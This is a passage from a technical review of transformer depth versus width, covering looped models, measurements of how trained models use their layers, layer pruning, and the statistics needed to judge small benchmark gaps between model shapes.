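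| Stored layers | Passes | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions on a given text | Math word problems | Variable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

When the results are converted to loss, looping the 12-layer model closes 33% of its gap to the 24-layer model, and looping the 4-layer model closes 45%. Another 12-layer version, which loops only its middle four layers, as Ouyang's models do, also closes 45%, near the one half in the Loopback appendix.

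The accuracy results differ from the loss results. The looped models recalled facts less accurately than the 24-layer model, but the 12-layer loop beat it on math problems and both loops beat it on variable assignment. The math result is fragile, since looping only the middle layers lowered the score from 34.3 to 28.3 with the same storage and executed depth.

When a looped model beats the 24-layer model, sharing weights must have helped training find a better solution. The 24-layer model is just as deep, so more depth can't fully explain the win. It could also copy any of the looped models exactly by giving its blocks identical weights.

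Part of a looped model's lead over a shallow one on reasoning tasks probably comes from sharing weights rather than from the added depth. Saunshi and colleagues tested this directly by training the 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks toward the same weights. Perplexity hardly changed (7.38 against 7.40), while accuracy rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on math problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on variable assignment. A weaker penalty lowered variable assignment to 42.5, so some of these differences are probably noise.

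### The Ouro models

Ouro, from Zhu and colleagues, is a much larger test. The 1.4-billion-parameter model runs 24 layers four times, for an executed depth of 96, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model runs 48 layers four times. Zhu and colleagues trained both on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller model scored 78.9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while Qwen3-4B, a conventional model from Alibaba with nearly three times the parameters, scored 72.9. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B scored higher, with 73.2 against 67.4 for the smaller Ouro model.

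This is weak evidence about looping. The two models were trained on different data, and Ouro's last training stage mixed in question-and-answer pairs and worked solutions, which can change benchmark scores a lot. The models also aren't matched on compute, since four passes through a 1.4-billion-parameter model take more operations per token than one pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

Stopping Ouro early varies depth while keeping the weights fixed. The smaller model scores 41 on MMLU after one pass, 60 after two, and 67 after three or four, then falls to 64 after eight, twice the number it trained with. However, Ouro after one pass is a poor shallow control, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, a conventional model of about the same size, scored 61. Training also optimizes the later passes, and in small looped models Zhu and colleagues found that the loss after the early passes got worse as training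 data grew.

Their controlled experiments are more useful. In one, models of 1 to 40 million parameters memorized invented biographies. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so repetition added no room for facts. In another, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. For expressions with 24 operations, the accuracies were:

| Model | Stored layers | Executed depth | Accuracy |
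|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 11.0% |
| Looped four times | 3 | 12 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 | 20.0% |
| Looped twice | 6 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 34.8% |

Each score is the best of three seeds. The 12-layer model could again represent what the 3-layer loop does, so its lower score comes from training. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a looped model needs fewer examples because it has fewer possible functions to search through.

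On ordinary text the result is reversed. They trained looped and ordinary models on 20 billion tokens of web text, with the ordinary model having a separate set of layers for each pass of the looped one. The ordinary models scored higher on average across six benchmarks at every size. In the four sizes they tabulate, from 170 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the lead was 1.5 to 2.3 points at two passes and 2.5 to 3.9 at four. The ordinary models also had two or four times the layer parameters, so this doesn't count against looping as a way to save storage.

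### Storage is matched, compute is not

An equal-storage comparison can show that more sequential computation helps a model with a fixed number of weights, but not that looping is the best use of that computation. In the Loopback comparison, the looped model does 2.5 times as many operations in its layers as the 8-layer model, or about 2.2 times as many when the output head is included. With the looped model's compute, the 8-layer model could have been trained on about 8.2 billion tokens instead of 3.8 billion, but nobody trained that baseline.

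The hardware savings are also smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Ouyang and colleagues measured nearly the same training speed and peak memory for the plain looped model as for the 20-layer one. Ouro needs a separate set of keys and values for each pass while it reads a prompt, but during generation it can keep just the last pass's set. Doing so lowered its score by 0.1 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

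Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Loop Your Transformer* that, at a fixed parameter count, looping the whole stack generally gave the lowest loss, though the gains shrank with more passes and eventually reversed in the smallest models. When compute was limited, looping only the middle layers reduced loss more for the compute used. Giving each pass its own small weight adjustments also helped, but a model with twice as many distinct layers still reached a lower loss for similar training compute.

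Looping did save compute in one setting. Models that made two passes and trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer operations than ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. But both figures are far above the usual 20. Someone with that much compute would normally train a larger ordinary model on fewer tokens per parameter, so that larger model is the right baseline for looping.

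*Truncate or Not?* (2026) uses that baseline. For each of three compute budgets, it picks the model size and token count that minimize the loss, once for ordinary models and once for models that make two passes, with three seeds each. At every budget, the looped models' loss was within 0.008 nats of the ordinary models', and they stored 27% to 32% fewer non-embedding parameters. At 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations the gap was smaller than its standard error, and with 8% more compute the looped model's loss was 0.007 nats lower. For two passes at these small budgets, looping needs almost no extra compute to match an ordinary model and saves more than a quarter of the non-embedding weights. Four passes, as in Ouro, might not do as well.

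## How trained models use their layers

Every comparison so far required training new models. Measuring what each layer does in an already trained model takes less compute. If the upper half of the layers does little, a shallower, wider model may be a better use of the parameters, but the measurements describe only the existing model, not the shallower one that would replace it.

### Measuring a layer

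Each layer adds an update to the running vector. The layer's relative contribution is the length of the update divided by the length of the vector. If the cosine similarity between the two is near zero, the layer writes something new. If it is negative, the layer erases something, and if it is positive, the layer strengthens what is already there.

A second measurement is to run a prompt normally, run it again with one layer's update left out, and record how much the output probabilities change. The same two runs also show whether later layers depended on the skipped layer. If u is a later layer's update in the normal run and u′ is its update in the second run, the dependence is |u − u′| / |u|, which is zero when the later layer made no use of the skipped one.

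The logit lens applies the model's output head to the running vector after an intermediate layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The experimenter then compares this prediction with the model's final one.

Researchers can compare two models by running the same text through both and fitting a linear map that predicts the deeper model's vector at one layer from the shallower model's vector at another. A low error means that the shallower model's vector contains most of the same information in a form that a linear map can extract.

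### The upper half of Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied these measurements to Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of their results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The relative contributions held steady through the first half of the stack, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the updates of the layers above it, but changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens.

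Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the next token's probabilities, with each layer working largely independently. They consider this wasteful for tasks where only the top few probabilities matter. However, these adjustments lower validation loss, so the later layers can still help a deeper model win a matched comparison on loss. Csordás and colleagues also suggest that width may be the bottleneck, because layers that work independently need all their information in the residual stream at once. They did not train a width-matched control to test this idea.

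They then tested whether models use more of their layers on harder questions. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, each extra hop required about one more layer. A shift of one or two layers would be hard to detect in an 80-layer model with only 20 questions per group, as in this test.

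They fitted a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. The evidence for this is weaker than for the skipping results because it comes from one pair of models, and the larger one is also about 3.3 times as wide. The pattern also shows only which layer of the smaller model matches best, and even that layer may leave much of the larger model's vector unexplained.

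Qwen 3 32B was the one exception to the general picture. Its late layers contributed more than its early ones, and it began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Training also affects how models use depth. Standard transformers of about 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic, used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, while finetuning a Llama model on similar problems only slightly changed how it used depth. Csordás and colleagues judged this by hand from a few examples.

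### What addition alone produces

Because of the dilution described earlier, some decline in relative contribution would appear even if every layer were equally useful. If all updates have the same length and unrelated directions, an update is about 32% as long as the running vector at layer 10, 16% at layer 40 and 12% at layer 70. This decline is smooth, so it can't explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama.

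Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out the same point for a measure based on the similarity between running vectors at different depths. Their effective depth is 1 if the vectors after every layer are equally informative copies of one another and L if they are all unrelated. In the example with unrelated updates, the vector after layer 6 makes up half of the vector after layer 12, and their similarity is 6/12. In general, the similarity between layers l and m is l/m. Putting this into the formula for effective depth gives

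2L / (L + 1),

which is less than 2 at any depth. A 64-layer model in which no two layers did the same thing would score 1.97.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models with 6 to 64 layers, and 15 scored 20% to 44% below this reference value. Most of the gap comes from updates that resemble one another. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below the reference once they corrected for unusually long vectors at the first token. They warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model leaves its layers unused, as the formula shows.

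### Qwen-2.5 from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, use the same term for a different quantity, the layer where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. They locate this layer in three ways: where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls to half its maximum, and where the lens first shares more than 30% of its top five tokens with the final prediction. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K, as a layer number and as a share of the stack.

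| Size | Layers | By cosine similarity | By distance to final prediction | By top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

The share changes little with model size within a column, apart from a mild rise in the two logit-lens columns, but it varies a lot between columns. By cosine similarity, the last quarter of the 32B model's layers only refine, while by top-five overlap, only the last few do. The choice of definition would therefore greatly change which "ineffective" layers to cut. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. In one distilled 1.5B model, the distance measure put effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K, layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest.

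The transition did not shift deeper as tasks got harder. For the 32B model in the table, the cosine measure put it at layer 43 on HellaSwag, 46 on GSM8K and 43 on AIME. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had about the same effective depth as their base models, so their better answers probably come from writing more steps rather than from more computation per token.

From this, Hu and colleagues conclude that "wider models gain new capabilities, while deeper models primarily gain precision". Their data can't support that. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and differ in width, while the 14B and 32B models are both deeper and wider than the 7B model. No two models are the same size but differ in depth and width, and the metrics don't measure what a model can do.

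### Chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that earlier tests were too imprecise to detect a change in depth use. Hu and colleagues had averaged over every token of long answers, and many of those tokens are easy even in a hard problem. Curth and colleagues instead used short family stories with one-word answers. For example, a story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and then ask how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The chains of relationships ran from 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test stories per length. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

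With the logit lens, most of the smaller models showed no difference between short and long chains. In the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Having more layers can't explain this within the Qwen2.5 family, because the 7B model has 28 layers, the same as the 1.5B model and eight fewer than the 3B model.

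The second method, causal patching, follows a fact as it moves between tokens. It changes one relation in a story, say from "brother" to "uncle", so that the answer changes, then runs the altered story with the original story's vector pasted in at one token and one layer. If the original answer comes back, that token still carried the fact at that layer. In pretrained models, the fact left its own token earlier when the chain of relations was longer, which suggests that the models spend more layers moving information between tokens. Each setting had at most 30 stories. In a simpler set of stories, the fact also reached the final token earlier for long chains, but this did not happen in more varied stories.

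The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories from the task, updating either all weights or only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. With either method, the models used more layers for longer chains. In the fully finetuned models, the correct answer also emerged in later layers for harder stories. However, these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which the models with add-on matrices handled well.

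These results qualify the claim that difficulty does not affect how models use their layers, but they are weak evidence that the extra layers were necessary. Every finetuned model, regardless of size, learned to solve new stories of the lengths it had trained on. A model can also spread computation over the layers it has even when fewer would be enough.

### Removing layers

Layer pruning is an older and cruder test. The best-known result comes from *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), which *Write Back the Δ* (2026) summarizes as showing that some models tolerate the removal of up to half of their deeper layers. The simplest version of the method removes a block of layers just below the last one, then briefly finetunes the remaining layers. Without finetuning, accuracy on question-answering tests soon falls to near chance as layers are removed, and the loss rises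 quickly even after small cuts. With finetuning, accuracy holds up to a threshold and then collapses. Csordás and colleagues note that removing half the layers barely affected MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did hurt math.

The effect of removing one layer is a poor predictor of the effect of removing several. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) explains that the effects aren't additive, because removing one layer changes the vectors that all later layers receive. Removing ten layers together may therefore badly damage a model even if removing any one of them is harmless.

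Pruning also produces a different model from the one in a width-matched comparison. A 12-layer model cut to 6 layers keeps its original width and half its layer parameters, and those weights were trained as part of the 12-layer model. A wider 6-layer control trained from scratch might do better or worse, and the pruned model's performance doesn't show which.

### Weak layers in matched models

Layers that are similar and contribute little individually can still reduce loss together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If 32 layers each made an independent noisy estimate of the same correction, the squared error of their average would be 1/32 of a single layer's. Removing one layer would raise that error by only 3%, but removing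 16 would double it. A test that skips one layer at a time would therefore understate how much the layers contribute together.

Averaging does not require layers to run in order, though, so if this explanation is right, a width-matched control should do about as well as the deep model. Training the control can test the explanation for a given model, which measurements on finished models can't do.

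Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. They found that each residual design's best learning rate was the same at every shape. Then they skipped layers, as Csordás and colleagues did, and swapped pairs of layers. The table shows the share of layer pairs in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models where skipping one layer changed the other's update by more than 45%, and where swapping them changed the loss by more than 15%.

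| Residual design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong skip effects | Strong swap effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Attention residuals, full version | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |

All six models have about 400 million parameters. Standard residuals were the only one of the three designs in which the deep model did worse than the shallow one, and also the design in which the late layers depended on one another least. The two kinds of evidence agree so far, although Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the cutoff at the last three quarters themselves.

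With Hyper-Connections, the deeper model had a loss 0.030 nats lower than the shallower one, but a cruder test suggested making both the Hyper-Connections and standard models shallower. The test removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Both models depended heavily on the first layer, and removing a single later layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

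### One base model, widened or deepened

*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* tests whether one attention head can replace another. The method deletes a head, scales up a second head in the same layer, and measures how much of the damage this repairs. A score of 1 means complete repair. The table gives the average score for the best substitute in the whole layer and for the better of only two candidates.

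| Model | Heads per layer | Parameters, with embeddings | Best in the layer | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, d = 768 | 12 | 124.4 million | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 12 layers, d = 1,152 | 18 | 250.4 million | 0.252 | 0.133 |
| 18 layers, d = 768 | 12 | 167.0 million | 0.215 | 0.133 |

The paper scores each head by how well the best substitute in its layer can replace it, and relates this score to the loss. Widening raised the score, while deepening barely changed it and lowered the loss more per added parameter. This is consistent with the added layers doing more independent work. But each head in an 18-head layer has 17 possible substitutes, compared with 11 in a 12-head layer, and the best of 17 tends to score higher even if no individual head is a better substitute. When each head has only two candidates, the widened and deepened models score the same. The paper counts the additional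 candidates as a real feature of the larger model, which is defensible, but relying on them weakens the case that depth and width add different kinds of computation.

A fair test would add a 12-layer model with d = 960, which has about 4% more layer parameters than the 18-layer one. The paper's fixed-size experiment changes only the number of heads per layer, from 6 to 12 to 24. The loss rose from 3.571 to 3.575 to 3.578 as heads became more replaceable. Changing the seed changed the loss of one of Ouyang and colleagues' models by about the same amount, 0.007 nats.

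### Regressions across released models

Csordás and colleagues regressed benchmark performance on depth, d and d_ff for 132 base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Depth was a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), even after they grouped the models by family.

The regression's coefficient on depth estimates what one more layer, with its own parameters, adds when d and d_ff stay the same, so it is not evidence that depth helps at a fixed parameter count. The regression also leaves out how much text each model was trained on, and developers tend to train larger models on more text.

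Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected more of these factors for 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained decision-tree models to predict scores on 12 benchmarks from size, training tokens, data mixture and architecture. Adding the other features to size and token count cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%. The features include the number of layers and the width, but the analysis doesn't estimate the effect of either at a fixed size. Architecture choices unrelated to scale had minor effects. Liu and colleagues describe the work as observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They trained new models to check two of their findings, both about the training data.

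Adding more models of the same kind would help only a little. Depth and width rise together in most model families, and McLeish and colleagues found that industry models lie near a single line, so the regression would include few deep, narrow models or shallow, wide ones. The remaining errors are also large. With all their features, Liu and colleagues' predictions missed a model's accuracy by 2 to 7 points on average, depending on the benchmark, whereas the closest pair in the T5 study of Tay and colleagues differed by 0.8 points.

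## When a small accuracy difference is more than noise

Matched deep and shallow models often score within a point or two of each other on benchmarks, and it isn't obvious when such a gap is more than noise. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports an average score of 52.0 over four benchmarks for a deeper 9-billion-parameter model and 50.8 for a wider one. Brown and colleagues found a gap in the other direction, with single-layer models about 0.3 points ahead of deeper ones.

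### What the two papers disclose

The Gemma Team states that its two models have the same number of parameters and that the gap, though small, is consistent across benchmarks. It considers this enough reason to switch to the deeper design. It doesn't report either model's depth or width, the names of the four benchmarks, the number of training tokens, the number of runs, or the uncertainty in the scores. The deeper test model was probably similar to the released 9B model, which has 42 layers and d = 3,584, but that is a guess.

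It is also unclear whether "the same number of parameters" includes embeddings. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so widening the model by 512 dimensions adds 131 million embedding weights, about 1.4% of the model.

In the later *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka calls this the only good like-for-like comparison of depth and width that Raschka knows of, but swaps the scores, giving 52.0 to the wider model and 50.8 to the deeper one. Google's *Gemma explained* and McLeish and colleagues get the direction right. However, McLeish and colleagues wrongly describe the deep and shallow models of Brown and colleagues as equal in parameters. On two of the four tasks, the six-layer models typically took up 230 MiB and the single-layer ones 110 MiB.

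*Gemma 2* reports how much the 9B model's MMLU score varied across 12 combinations of prompt format and evaluation method. The standard deviation was 0.9 points. (The first version of the report prints this as 0.009, which confirms the unit.) This is not the uncertainty of the 1.2-point gap. If the team had picked a format at random for each model and benchmark, and all four benchmarks were as sensitive to format as MMLU, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 0.9 · √2 / √4 ≈ 0.64 points from formatting alone. The gap would then be just under two standard deviations. Presumably both models got the same prompts, though, in which case much of this variation cancels. Scoring both models in all 12 formats would show how often the deeper one stays ahead.

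Brown and colleagues disclose far more. They trained small text classifiers from scratch on four tasks, using ten kinds of attention and three runs per combination, and they print the mean and standard deviation of every cell. The averages over the ten kinds of attention, in percent, are:

| Task | Deepest models (4 or 6 layers) | One layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, read as tokens | 84.8 | 84.7 | −0.1 |
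| Movie reviews, read as bytes | 61.2 | 60.8 | −0.4 |
| Listops (nested list operations) | 34.2 | 35.7 | +1.5 |
| Matching related documents | 63.9 | 64.0 | +0.1 |

Without Listops, the deeper models would be ahead by about 0.1 points. Listops runs often stay at 17% to 20% accuracy for a while, and only some then jump to 36% to 38%. With Linformer attention, the single-layer model averaged 37.0 and the deep model averaged 29.9. The deep model's standard deviation was 8.9, about what one stuck run out of three would produce. This comparison alone accounts for nearly half of the Listops gap. Brown and colleagues may be right to think wide models are more likely to make the jump, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the jump happens.

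The single-layer models were at a disadvantage because they were smaller and because the other settings came from an existing benchmark suite that used the deepest shapes. The data therefore support the claim that a single wide layer does about as well as deeper models on these tasks more strongly than the claim that it outperforms them. Neither claim carries over easily to decoders pretrained on text.

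### How many questions a small gap needs

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move with a new sample of the same size. Suppose the two Gemma models had each answered 1,000 questions. With accuracies near 50%, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 2.2 points, so a gap of 1.2 points is about half a standard error.

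This calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison instead, which uses the difference between the two models on each question. Hard questions are usually hard for both models, so much of the noise cancels. A question counts +1 if only the deep model gets it right, −1 if only the wide model does, and 0 otherwise. If the models differ in correctness on a share q of n questions, and the gap is δ, then

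standard error = √((q − δ²) / n).

If exactly one model is right on q = 20% of n = 1,000 questions, the standard error of the accuracy gap is 1.4 points. With a gap of 1.2 points, the deep model would be the one that was right on 106 of those 200 questions, and the wide model on 94. A fair coin flipped 200 times could easily land heads 106 times. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to +4.0 points.

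The same formula gives the number of questions an experiment needs. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − δ²) / δ².

With a gap of 1.2 points and 20% disagreement, a paired comparison needs about 10,900 questions. An unpaired comparison would need about 27,200 per model. The table gives the paired requirement for other cases, including the 0.8-point gap between the closest pair of T5 models that Tay and colleagues tested.

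| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 900 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 1.2 points | 5,400 | 10,900 | 16,300 |
| 0.8 points | 12,300 | 24,500 | 36,800 |
| 0.3 points | 87,200 | 174,400 | 261,600 |

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. This is reasonable for comparing different products, but accuracy usually differs by less between model shapes. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, 1,000 questions give 80% power only for gaps of about 4 points or more.

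Four benchmarks of 2,700 questions each would be enough for the Gemma average, and some benchmarks are much larger. The choice of questions may therefore not be the main weakness of the Gemma comparison.

The formulas assume independent questions. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error for an Anthropic model 3.05 times the naive one. By that measure, DROP is about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A paired comparison needs the same correction, applied to the differences between the two models' scores.

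Sampling answers adds more noise, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Miller suggests averaging over several attempts per question. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 attempt to 10 lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options don't have this noise.

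Published error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% below their true size. A gap of two reported standard errors would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 true standard errors.

### Noise from the training run

With enough questions, a paired test can show that one trained model is more accurate than another, but not that the difference comes from the model's shape, because training the same shape with another seed would give a different model.

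van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how different such models are. They trained decoders of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Final accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were not. On two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, they measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found about 0.5. If a test has four options and the answers are spread evenly, this means that two runs pick different options on 37.5% of the questions. Some of those questions don't affect the paired test because both answers are wrong. Still, 20% disagreement in correctness is not a high figure for small models, even when the architecture is the same.

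Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with loss spikes and much lower accuracy. If a fifth of runs at that size go wrong, a comparison of two single runs has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the risk matters for shape comparisons because some of McLeish and colleagues' widest models also had loss spikes. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict the bad runs from statistics of the weights, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute.

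Allen-Zhu (2025) reports larger effects in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the random initialization or the data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Much of this variation remained across eight seeds with the data order fixed, though HellaSwag scores were steadier. If 2 to 4 points is the range across eight runs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points.

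The noise can be much smaller in larger models and in averages over many benchmarks. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a 3B model whose benchmark averages for three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. Training on synthetic sequences before ordinary text raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, although some individual benchmarks improved with one seed and got worse with another.

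These numbers allow a rough estimate for the Gemma pair. With one run per shape and a seed standard deviation of s points, the variance of the gap is about 2s² from training plus 0.18 from 10,900 paired questions. If s is 0.25, the standard error is 0.56 points and the gap of 1.2 points is 2.2 standard errors. If s is 1, the standard error is 1.5 points and the gap is less than one standard error. For a 9B model trained for a long time, s is probably closer to 0.25, but the Gemma Team published nothing that would settle it. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points with 80% power would take about a dozen runs of each shape if s is 1, while three would be more than enough if s is 0.25.

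Running more seeds doesn't help on a benchmark where every model scores at chance. Allen-Zhu tested models of this scale on a simple 2-hop task. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then states that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the years of the second group. All the models did no better than chance. A tie between a deep and a shallow model on such a test is not evidence that depth doesn't matter. Allen-Zhu also warns against relying on loss instead, since some architectures reach a low loss early by memorizing and then reason poorly, and recommends synthetic tasks, where the differences are larger. In the arithmetic experiments of Ye and colleagues, for example, a deep model beat a shallow one by 25 points, far more than a seed effect of one or two points.

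### Three seeds of the Loopback comparison

The seed noise in loss is small enough to estimate from a few runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained the standard 20-layer transformer and Loopback, their looped model, with three seeds each. Loopback's loss minus the standard model's was −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 nats. The mean is −0.0033, and the calculation of its uncertainty goes as follows:

- The standard deviation of the three differences is 0.0039.
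- Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.0023.
- With only three values, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side, instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate.

The interval runs from −0.0131 to +0.0064 nats. It includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish which model is better.

Three seeds are enough to detect a larger effect. Loopback's differences from the plain looped model were −0.0615, −0.0660 and −0.0716, giving an interval from −0.079 to −0.054. If the advantage over the standard model really is 0.0033 nats, detecting it with 80% power would take about 13 seeds.

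Training two models with the same seed is supposed to cancel some noise, because both read the data in the same order. It seems to have helped little here. Ouyang and colleagues trained eight architectures at the 191M scale with the same two seeds. Switching seeds lowered the loss of five, by up to 0.009 nats, and raised the loss of the other three. If data order were the main source of noise, most of the losses should have moved in the same direction. A shared seed also doesn't give different architectures the same starting weights.

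Pooling those eight pairs of runs gives a seed standard deviation of about 0.003 nats, or 0.0045 for the difference between two single runs. Both are less than a tenth of the 0.05 nats of run-to-run variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020. In the earlier sweeps at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Fahim and Karim's best depths beat the runners-up by less than 0.02 nats, a gap that would be clear at the smaller noise level but too small to detect at the larger one. They ran only one seed per shape, so they couldn't measure their own noise level.

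The interval also depends on the validation text. Ouyang and colleagues scored every model on the same 1,024 sequences, about 4.2 million tokens, so new seeds don't show how the gap would change on other text.

### Unequal tuning

Running more seeds doesn't correct for an unequal search over training settings. At 778M parameters and 24 layers, Loopback's loss was 0.0016 nats lower than the standard model's. The standard model used a learning rate of 0.001, carried over from other runs, while Loopback used 0.0015, chosen after a comparison with 0.002. When Ouyang and colleagues reran the standard model at 0.0015, Loopback's loss was 0.0004 nats higher than the standard model's.

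A larger search also lowers the best loss by luck alone. If an experimenter tries four equally good settings for one shape and keeps the run with the lowest loss, that run will look about one seed standard deviation better than a typical one. With the estimate above, that is 0.0033 nats, as large as Loopback's average lead over the standard model. That experiment tried four learning rates for the standard model at this scale, so luck may have favored it. The usual remedy is to rerun the chosen setting for each shape with new seeds and leave the tuning runs out of the comparison.

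*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) raises a related objection. The paper considers it risky to vary only the seed to get score distributions for comparing models, or to use a single fixed seed to make results replicable. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers it reviewed used at least one practice it considers risky. It considers it safe to tune the seed like any other setting, or to use several seeds to measure how sensitive training is to the seed. The objection has some force for shape comparisons. If the learning rate suits only the deep model, running ten seeds measures the accuracy difference more precisely but leaves the comparison unfair. That is a reason to tune each shape before running the seeds, but using several seeds is still the only direct way to measure run-to-run noise.

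### Many benchmarks

The Gemma Team argues that the gap is consistent across benchmarks. If the four benchmarks were independent and the models equally good, all four would still favor the same model one time in eight, so the agreement would be weak evidence. The benchmarks aren't independent, because all four scores for each model come from the same checkpoint, and a lucky training run would raise them all.

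Testing more benchmarks also produces more false alarms. If there is no real difference, 13 independent tests at the 5% level have a 49% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here requiring p < 0.004 on each benchmark. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, applied a correction of this kind to a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

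Averaging over benchmarks avoids this problem only if no single test dominates the average. Ouyang and colleagues ran their 3B looped model for three loops instead of the two used in training, which raised its average over 13 tasks by 0.72 points. RTE, which has only 277 questions, rose by 7.2 points, or 20 questions, and accounted for 0.56 of the 0.72. The other 12 tasks barely improved on average.

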